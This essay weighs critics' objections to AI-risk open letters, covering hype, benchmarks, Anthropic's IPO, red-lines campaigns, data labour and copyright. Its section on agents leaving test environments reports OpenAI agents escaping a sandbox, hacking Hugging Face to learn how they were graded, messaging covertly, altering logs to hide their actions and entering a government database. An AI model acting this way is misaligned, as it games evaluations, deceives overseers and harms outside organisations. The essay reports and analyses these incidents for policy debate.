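The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, avoids some of the wording that the DAIR authors disliked. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The organisers' preamble describes superintelligence as a system far better than all humans at nearly every cognitive task, which many leading AI companies aim to build within the coming decade. It lists several resulting worries, from people losing their economic value to human extinction.

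This text does not mention digital minds. The organisers name AI companies as responsible and distinguish superintelligence from useful "AI tools". Stuart Russell, who signed, said the demand was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* quotes another signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, as saying that by "superintelligence" companies mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads".

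Even so, the objection applies to any letter that names superintelligence. The organisers defined the danger by the companies' own description of their goal. Someone who had never heard of superintelligence would learn from the statement that several firms expect to build it within ten years, and that Hinton and Bengio take the prospect seriously enough to want it banned. Enterprise AI World's article noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign, but they could still benefit from having Hinton and Bengio treat the prospect as credible.

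When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took twenty years, Bender said she would be too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen". If she is right, the ban forbids something no company can do, and its main effect is to make the companies' ambitions look realistic. Hanna also questioned the definition's assumptions that intelligence is a single quantity and that whoever has more of it dominates the rest. Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill us without being intelligent.

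Some laws already ban things that nobody is known to have done. Many countries prohibit human cloning, for example, and it would be odd to call those laws an advertisement for cloning. A critic could fairly reply that no cloning firm was about to sell shares worth billions. But the objection then depends on whether warnings bring in money, which is a question of fact.

Bender's charge also applies only in part to the statement, because people who ask for a ban on superintelligence do not believe it is inevitable. The pause letter was more open to the charge of treating AI's progress as inevitable. Its signatories wanted society to have time to "adapt" to disruptions that they said AI "will cause", and the DAIR authors answered that the race to build larger systems is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". This criticism fits the pacing letter of 2026 even better,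 since its signatories asked only for tools to slow AI development.

The clearest recent example of doom and hype in one message came from Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, who was not asking for a ban. In November 2026 he wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He warned that humanity could lose control of it, and said the industry could still deliver a future in which people have more power over their lives. He was reacting to an unverified claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

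### Whether the warnings overstated AI's abilities

A warning is hype only if it exaggerates. An engineer who reports that a bridge may fall down is not advertising the bridge. So the critics need to show that AI systems are less capable than the signatories imply, which was easier in 2023 than it is now.

Bender called doomerism hype in a thread about a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had warned their board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The new model could reportedly solve school-level maths problems when it had enough computing power. Bender observed that a calculator with a tiny solar cell does this more reliably. She was right to complain that Reuters had relied on unnamed sources and could not verify the claim. But the researchers were excited about where the method might lead, which the calculator comparison did not address.

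By 2026 people were arguing about research mathematics. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, a Spanish-language summary of Gebru's views, she complains that OpenAI uses complex mathematical advances to impress the public and suggest a superintelligence that does not exist. She also says that politicians rely on press releases when they should ask mathematicians. Bender had mocked the abilities themselves in 2023, whereas Gebru objects to what OpenAI wants people to conclude from them. Her advice to ask mathematicians is sound, as Alpöge's unverified proof shows.

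The most quoted numbers come from programming. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. On the podcast, Hanna read from a newsletter in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that Claude 2, the best model when the test came out in late 2023, solved 2 per cent of the problems, and that Claude Mythos Preview now solved 93.9 per cent.

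Bender and Hanna were unimpressed, and gave three reasons:

- A good score on a narrow test does not show that a system can do the job in the real world. (Researchers say that such a test lacks external validity.)
- The companies do not disclose their training data, so the answers may have been in it.
- Companies often write the tests themselves and then announce that they have passed.

The complaint about training data is the most serious one for SWE-bench. Its test problems come from public code, which companies use to train their models. Claude 2 was released before the test and Mythos long after it, so some of the rise could come from models that had already seen the answers. The complaint about companies writing their own tests does not apply, since university researchers created SWE-bench. Judging real-world ability requires looking at real work.

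In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, released the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. The Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on paid computer projects from fields such as architecture, product design and video games, and the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them. This supports Bender and Hanna's view that scores on narrow tests do not show what a system can do at work. It also counts against the claim that people who warn about AI exaggerate its powers, because the Center itself published evidence that AI could not yet do most of this work. The figure is a year old, and the Center reported steady improvement even then.

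When Krueger told Sanders in April 2026 that the leading companies used AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna asked what the evidence was. In November Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that Claude had accounted for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. The figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, and it does not show how much of the code people had to check or correct.

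Customers' spending is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, compared with about 1,500 in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Most of its revenue growth came from customers who pay for what they use. Fear of missing out would explain why a firm tries Claude, but after a few months of large bills the firm would presumably question whether it was worth the money.

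OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. This also counts against the critics, because a system that only produced plausible text and couldn't write working code would not have managed it. On the whole, people who said in 2023 that AI would soon program well and do serious mathematics have been closer to the truth than people who laughed at them. None of this shows that anyone will build a system that beats all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

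Bender's answer does not depend on any particular result. She calls it a "citation to the future" when people excuse a system's faults by promising what it will do later. Nobody sells a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by promising that a later model will get 50. Judging a system by what it does now is a good rule for buyers. The rule suits governments less well because they have to plan for events that have not happened yet, such as floods, and most of the letters asked governments to act.

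### Whether warnings make money for the companies

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the most careful analysis of the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which it treats as one premise of a formal argument. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and the speed of the resulting race then made people worry about extinction. The dates fit this explanation, since ChatGPT came out four months before the pause letter. But the warnings might still have increased the investment that ChatGPT started.

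In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discussed, and checked whether shares that were more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Of the four kinds, only news about misinformation made a reliable difference, of about half a percentage point a month, so AI risk in general does not seem to move share prices much. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in those years, and the study tests whether investors demand higher returns for bearing risk, not whether a chief executive's warning attracts them.

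Warnings about AI's dangers probably helped AI companies attract investors and engineers at first. In a discussion under *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled that OpenAI was founded as an AI safety organisation. The commenter thought Altman seemed to have talked up existential risk to win funding, then played it down once that became more profitable. Someone replied that AI companies "definitely don't" need such fears to attract investors and engineers any more. Both may be right, since they are describing different periods.

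In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence made the best case that warnings still help AI companies financially. The analyst reasoned that if the models are dangerous enough, businesses and governments must buy AI to defend themselves against AI, so optional spending becomes compulsory. For AI companies, the threat is then "a factor in their favor". Some investors also welcomed the attention that Anthropic's warnings were getting as it prepared to sell shares, though the article adds that investors disagree.

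That share sale, in November 2026, is the closest thing to a test of this objection. Anthropic's filing with the regulator contained more than 90 pages of risks, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that they included "existential risks to humanity". The same filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which might give the company an advantage over its competitors. So investors read in one document about a danger to humanity and a reason to buy shares, both of which came from the same ability.

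Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. Amodei said in a message that day that AI could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade and that people might lose control of it, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The sale and the message together illustrate Bender's objection that warnings about AI advertise its power.

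The warnings did not frighten investors away, but the sale does not show that they attracted anyone. Companies put frightening risks in these filings mainly because investors can sue them for leaving something out. Investors also had a more ordinary reason to buy, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times the figure for the year before.

Warnings can also harm the company. Jacob Coxon left two months before he was due to receive his shares, and news of his resignation over the danger reached more than 100 million people within days. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports him saying he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. His warning led David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, to call for a pause in the share sale until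 Coxon's claims were investigated. Politicians from both parties proposed new laws or said the danger frightened them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Such a warning would be more likely to put passengers off than to convince them that the aircraft was advanced.

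The companies gave up more when they acted on their fears. OpenAI paused model training after its agents' break-in, and Anthropic delayed Mythos, which must have lost both of them money. Customers' interest in Mythos suggests that withholding a dangerous model can advertise it, but a company cannot keep this up for long, because advertising only makes money if people can eventually buy the product. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of new models for "as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors bought shares anyway, whether or not they believed him.

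If the critics are right about hype, it hurts investors too. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) asked the US financial regulator to stop the sale, and his argument did not rely on extinction. He pointed to unaudited results for 2026 and nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, and he expected workers, small investors and pensioners to lose their money when the bills came due.

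## The objection that the harms are vague and speculative

Several AI ethics scholars objected to the letters because people who warn of extinction have no figures that anyone can look up. Scherer, by contrast, based his case against Anthropic's share sale on public spending commitments.

The scholars made two complaints, often together. They said that the signatories do not explain how the harm would come about, and that they have no evidence for it. A warning can have either fault without the other. Doctors in the 1950s had strong statistics linking smoking with lung cancer decades before scientists could show how smoke causes a tumour. A film about a robot uprising may show every step of the disaster without giving anyone a reason to expect it. The signatories could answer the first complaint by drafting their letters better, but they would need events or experiments to answer the second.

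### What the signatories left undefined

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". That phrase determined which work would have to stop under the pause letter. Power could mean the computing used in training, test scores, or what the finished system can do once a company connects it to other software. A model could beat GPT-4 on one measure and trail it on another. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody can check compliance with an undefined limit. In their defence, only a handful of laboratories could have trained such a system in 2023, and those laboratories would have known that the signatories meant them.

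The extinction statement gave critics even less to check, since its signatories did not mention any way in which AI might kill people. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous and suggests a machine acting on its own, rather than people using AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They thought that any harm we might fear from a rogue AI would be far more likely to come from a "rogue human" using AI, and would come much sooner.

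The remedy depends on the cause. If the danger is a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a disease, a government might restrict who can use the chatbot. That restriction would not stop a system from escaping its laboratory before it is released.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the pause letter cited, had argued in her research that present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. This could happen without a terrorist using AI or an AI escaping human control. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. So a critic of the letters can believe in existential risk and still think the signatories have described it badly.

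The signatories of the extinction statement can reasonably answer that the organisers kept it short on purpose, so that people who feared engineered diseases and people who feared runaway machines could both sign. Naming one cause would have lost some of them. The pause letter's signatories could also point to its footnotes, which cite work by Hendrycks.

But the longer explanation has been slow to reach the public. The Indian Express' *'We need to slow down'* (September 2026) observed that laboratories and researchers often warn of extinction but "seldom provide a clear explanation". Its own example was an agent that hacks a booking system because its user asked for the cheapest flight. This shows how a machine might follow an instruction too literally, but not how that could lead to human extinction.

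### Speculative harms and documented ones

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest comparison between imagined harms and real ones in March 2023, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the pause letter's signatories that misinformation, effects on labour, and safety are three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the signatories had chosen a futuristic version of each risk and ignored the version already hurting people.

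In response to the signatories' worry about machine-made propaganda, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that propaganda is easy to write but hard to spread. Freely available language models had been able to write it for some time, and nobody had prominently used them to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about ordinary users who trust plausible text. For example, the technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

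On labour, the critics thought the signatories had taken OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value. A model's marks in exams written for humans are little guide to its usefulness at work, so they did not expect all jobs to disappear. But they could already see AI companies gaining power at the expense of workers and artists.

Third, they contrasted the loss of control over civilisation with a security problem. Users had already tricked almost every chatbot into leaking confidential details. Narayanan and Kapoor expected worse once companies connected language models to other software, because attackers could then hijack a personal assistant to expose someone's data or shut down a system. Existing models were vulnerable, so such attacks did not require a major advance in the models' abilities.

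Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a pause could work. The signatories had compared AI with human cloning and other technologies that governments had held back. But language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and a compressed one could already run on a laptop. The two preferred to regulate each application through product safety and consumer protection, since a search engine and a medical assistant cause different kinds of harm.

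Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about propaganda has held up fairly well, at least by their own account. In December 2024 they published a study of 78 election deepfakes, which they list in *At a glance* under the title "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem". But the comparisons don't fully support their title, and show at most which problem to tackle first. The existence of a present harm doesn't make a future one imaginary, and a chatbot that leaks secrets today is no evidence about whether a later system might escape.

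Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In May 2023 the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change, which the extinction statement left out, had very likely begun to be catastrophic. They asked whether extinction by AI was equally pressing and suggested two possible answers, both awkward for the signatories.

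Lazar and his co-authors argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. If the signatories instead believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate, they should give more weight to the harms already under way. Lazar and his co-authors suspected that most signatories held the second view. They also doubted that a society that would not do the hard work on present risks could handle future ones.

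This argument works well against the company chiefs, who kept their data centres open, but less well against everyone else on the list. A danger ten years away may be urgent if preparing for it takes ten years, and a government that wants trained inspectors and a working treaty by 2033 cannot start in 2032. Some people who fear extinction have also since accepted the first answer, including the four non-profits that asked a California court in November 2026 to halt the companies' work.

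Lazar and colleagues endorsed the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious danger without complete proof, and wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and prepare for new ones. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted "god-like AI." The superintelligence statement's condition of strong public support reflected a similar concern two years later.

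Bender and Hanna were less accommodating in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, their Scientific American essay that August. They argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

### Risks without a track record

Hendrycks gave Reuters the standard reply in March 2023, when he said it was sensible to consider black swan events, which look unlikely but would have devastating consequences. Extinction is the extreme case. It can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it, so there can never be a documented example to learn from. If only documented harms counted, physicists in 1940 would also have had to dismiss their worries about the atomic bomb.

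This reply would defend a warning about any imagined catastrophe, including an alien invasion, which has no track record either. The physicists had no precedent, but they could explain the danger because they could calculate how much energy a chain reaction would release. The complaints of vagueness and speculation are connected because, when a danger has no history, the case for it depends on an account of how it would happen. A one-sentence statement gives neither a history nor an account, so its readers have only the signatories' reputations to go on.

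Some people who fear extinction from AI estimate its probability. In a July 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that these estimates are too unreliable to inform policy, calling them speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many thousands of fires, but there are no records of AI wiping out a species, so an expert's estimate of 10 per cent mostly reflects how worried that expert is.

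Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* went further, arguing that the longer the forecast, the more unknowns there are, which makes it impractical to plan around such forecasts. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI worry instead that the proof governments want before they make rules may come too late to prevent harm. Poor forecasts are a reason to avoid elaborate plans for one particular disaster, but a much weaker reason to delay measures that would help in many disasters, such as a duty to report accidents or a reliable way to shut a system down.

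### The red-lines call

The organisers of the red-lines call tried in September 2025 to be more definite. One of them, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, said that if nations could not agree on what they wanted to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers then published examples of what governments might prohibit. Some concern what people do with AI:

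- giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deceiving users into thinking that they are talking to a human;
- generating sexual abuse material involving children.

Others concern what the systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation, or helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Under a "termination principle", nobody could develop a system that people could not switch off at once if they lost control of it.

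The call answers the complaint about missing explanations much better than either 2023 letter. Several of its examples are present harms that AI ethics scholars have documented for years, and its website lists Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute with Whittaker. The organisers also cited a testable forecast that AI systems might be able to copy themselves across the internet unaided as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the median guess.

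Even so, the organisers said that the campaign did not endorse any specific red line and would leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Signatories have therefore asked governments to draw lines without committing themselves to where those lines should be. Mitchell could fairly ask what "meaningful human control" means, as she did about "more powerful than GPT4".

To meet their deadline, the organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would publish a list in July. By December, either the UN General Assembly or a group of willing countries would open the way to treaty negotiations. The campaign also reported that the same six dangers, including loss of control and attacks on computer systems, had "surfaced independently" at each of its six workshops.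 This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops itself.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, found little in the governments' statements about how to stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, while Japan, Türkiye and the large Group of 77 developing countries (which spoke jointly with China) did not mention them. The Dialogue will next meet in May 2027, five months after the deadline.

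Agreement was more likely on autonomous weapons, because diplomats had a specific proposal and the harm was not hypothetical. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the UN talks agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 of them wanted a binding treaty soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The talks run by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the treaty.

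In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of enforcement or verification, and recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to prevent accidental escalation between rivals. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side explained how this would work.

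By late November, with a month to go, governments had reached no general agreement on red lines. The scholars were right to ask for specific, documented harms, but the weapons talks suggest that a clear proposal about a real harm can still fail when the countries that make the product do not want the rule.

### Agents that left their test environments

The World Economic Forum (2025) listed boundaries that AI systems must not cross, including breaking into computer systems and copying themselves without permission. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

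The AI agents were supposed to carry out an internal security test without internet access. Hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them. They also exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and altered logs to hide what they had done. No human told them to do any of this, although OpenAI's staff had given them a nearly impossible task.

The public knows these details partly because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on the case and published a 91-page report. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this much. This complicates the demand for evidence, because the companies hold most of it and decide how much their critics see.

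Agents under evaluation at OpenAI later used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some attacked a public software repository and tried to upload malicious code. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. He did so on the day of the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In a smaller Australian case, an AI assistant asked to book a popular gym class exploited a software fault and removed another member from the waiting list.

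Anyone who dismissed all loss of control over AI as science fiction in 2023 was wrong. Agents are now on record as having left a closed environment, communicated when they were not supposed to, hidden what they did and entered other organisations' computers.

Critics still dispute the vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) took the incidents seriously but objected that "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures the important questions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom who say they have no special knowledge of AI, found little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Volition may not matter much, though, because the two writers accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and Hugging Face's engineers had the same damage to repair either way.

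None of this establishes a risk of extinction, which would require an irreversible loss of control. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it. The agents were looking for information about a test, and nobody has shown that they had any aim beyond it. To threaten humanity, a system would have to survive determined efforts to remove it, gather resources for a long time, and find a way to kill people in every part of the world. The incidents provide only slight evidence about the first of these abilities and almost none about the others.

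Tristan Harris, the former Google design ethicist, told NBC that one author of the incident report had described the events as roughly halfway to a full AI takeover. That estimate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much a full takeover would involve or whether the second half would be much harder. A graded scale is more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* provides one, running from Level 0, the normal operation of AI systems, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that control them. It counts the Hugging Face break-in as documented evidence that a worrying pattern now occurs in practice. With such a scale, a government can respond to a break-in without first settling whether AI will end the world.

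In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that connecting language models to other software would create new risks, which was a better guide to what happened in 2026 than the pause letter's talk of nonhuman minds. But they expected human attackers to hijack the assistants, and nobody had hijacked the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had also expected rogue humans to come well before rogue AI.

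Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their position into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say utopian and dystopian forecasts both do. They applied the theory to the break-ins on 14 September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which uses without scare quotes a phrase close to the one they had listed under "sci-fi worries" three years earlier. At more than 13,000 words, the essay is their most substantial work on AI safety since the original theory.

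They present it as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Safety researchers, they write, have mostly treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Taking the incidents seriously has not obviously made them more supportive of emergency powers. In another essay four months earlier, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance", they asked whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention.

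## The objection that labour and data exploitation are left out

The break-ins of 2026 gave people who fear a loss of control some of the evidence they had lacked in 2023. The harms that the Stochastic Parrots authors looked for in the pause letter and did not find had plenty of evidence behind them from the start. In their reply through the DAIR Institute, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms from these systems". They named these:

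- "worker exploitation and massive data theft", from which a handful of companies profit;
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces "systems of oppression" and endangers the information people rely on;
- the concentration of power in a few hands, which makes society less equal.

They also disagreed with the signatories about who should make decisions about AI. The signatories had written that unelected tech leaders should not make them. The DAIR authors agreed, but did not want academics to decide either, because most of those enjoying the "AI summer" depended on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people AI already affects most to have a say, such as immigrants who run into "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

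The claim that the pause letter addressed none of AI's ongoing harms was too strong. Its signatories worried about machine-made propaganda, called for watermarks and liability, and objected to concentrated power when they expressed distrust of unelected tech leaders. They also asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". But they did not mention the people whom companies pay to help build AI systems, or the writers and artists whose work is used to train them.

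The signatories almost certainly knew that AI could harm workers. The first footnote of the letter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, cites the 2021 catalogue of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which covers worsening job quality and damage to creative livelihoods. The same footnote cites a study of how many workers' tasks language models might affect. The signatories took up only the risk that people would lose their jobs to AI, and not the situation of people who had jobs because of it, which worried the DAIR authors.

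### The people who train the systems

Data work is the paid labelling, rating and filtering of the content on which companies train AI systems. A language model learns from text that includes descriptions of rape, torture and child abuse, and will reproduce such material unless prevented. Companies therefore pay people to read and label examples, then use the labels to train a second program that recognises and blocks similar text. Other workers compare a chatbot's answers to the same question, and the company adjusts the chatbot to favour the kind of answer the workers prefer.

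Gebru wrote about these workers before the pause letter, in an October 2022 Noema essay with Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli called "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence". The best-known case followed in January 2023, two months before the letter, when Billy Perrigo reported in TIME magazine on Kenyans who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a particularly graphic passage.

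Sama replied that the $12.50 had to cover all its costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. The pay was close to the local minimum for a receptionist, which TIME gave as $1.52 an hour, but Sama's workers had to read about child abuse. The evidence of trauma also goes beyond a reporter's interviews with a few workers. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for the same contractor. They were removing posts rather than training a chatbot, but the material was much the same.

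These workers matter even to someone who cares only about AI safety. The pause letter's signatories wanted laboratories to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned". Companies do much of this with human labels and ratings, so a laboratory that followed the advice would probably have needed more data workers. The Kenyans were doing this kind of safety work, since their labels helped keep abusive text out of ChatGPT.

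In May 2024, 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Kenya wrote an open letter to President Biden, saying that their working conditions amounted to "modern day slavery" and that many of them earned less than $2 an hour. They asked the United States to protect their right to form unions as it negotiated a trade deal with Kenya. Unlike the signatories of the pause letter, they were describing their own experience. DAIR has helped other labellers and moderators investigate and describe their own workplaces through the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli leads.

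Since 2023, companies have also started to seek doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check difficult answers, and they pay them far better than other data workers. Mercor, a firm that recruits such people, said in late 2025 that it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to about 30,000 specialists. So it would be wrong to call all data work exploitation.

But even in rich countries the work can be insecure. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Documents Wired saw suggested the firm was using their ratings to train a system that could do the rating itself. *Fear Grows That AI Is Permanently Eliminating Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes workers across the wider labour market who have lost their jobs and now train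 the AI systems meant to replace them.

Reliable totals are hard to find because AI companies hire through contractors, who often subcontract, and many workers have to sign confidentiality agreements. Most of the evidence of exploitation therefore comes from investigations of particular firms, which weakens the case that it is typical of data work. The secrecy is also a reason to include a clause on data work in a letter to governments, since they can make companies disclose what reporters can't find out.

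### Training on other people's work

"Massive data theft" referred to the text, images and music that companies copied to train their systems, mostly without asking. Lawsuits over this copying had already begun when the pause letter appeared. Getty Images, which sells photographs, had sued Stability AI early in 2023, claiming that the company copied more than 12 million of its pictures to train an image generator. Three artists had separately sued Stability AI and others in January.

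Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, and Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, both signed the pause letter. They could agree that systems more powerful than GPT-4 were dangerous while their companies fought over who owned the training data. A clause on consent would probably have lost the organisers at least one of those signatures, which suggests one advantage of leaving the subject out.

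Writers and artists organised their own appeals. In July 2023 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, published a letter asking AI companies to get consent and pay for the books they used, and thousands of authors signed it. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, published a one-sentence statement against training generative AI on creative work without a licence. It drew more than 10,000 signatures within days. Newton-Rex also runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data.

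Courts have only partly supported the charge of "theft". In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, because the use was transformative and therefore fair use, an exception to copyright. But he did not excuse its downloading of more than seven million pirated copies. Two days later another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In November 2025 Getty lost most of its London case. It had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

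Anthropic settled the case over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The sum was large for a copyright case, but it covered the piracy and not the training, so it set no price that companies must pay to train a model on a book. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to respect copyright holders' opt-outs, but an author who doesn't know about the opt-out, or doesn't use it in time, has not consented in any ordinary sense.

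However, an author can object to a lawful use of her book, so the scholars' complaint does not depend on winning in court. They need to show that companies took the work without asking and made money from it, and there is little dispute about either point.

### The Pro-Human declaration

The Future of Life Institute had a chance to answer this objection in March 2026, when it published the Pro-Human declaration. According to the Institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The union American Federation of Teachers helped draft it, according to the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, endorsed the declaration.

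Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) and other press reports counted 34 principles, but the published text contains 33. The table compares these principles with the harms and demands in the DAIR reply of 2023.

| DAIR reply, 2023 | Nearest principle in the declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exploitation of data workers | None |
| Creative work taken without consent or payment | None |
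| Synthetic media that people mistake for human work | Labels on AI-generated content; AI must identify itself as artificial |
| Synthetic media that reproduces oppression | None |
| Concentration of power | No AI monopolies, no bailouts, prosperity "shared broadly", no undue influence over rules |
| Builders accountable for what their products do | Liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives |
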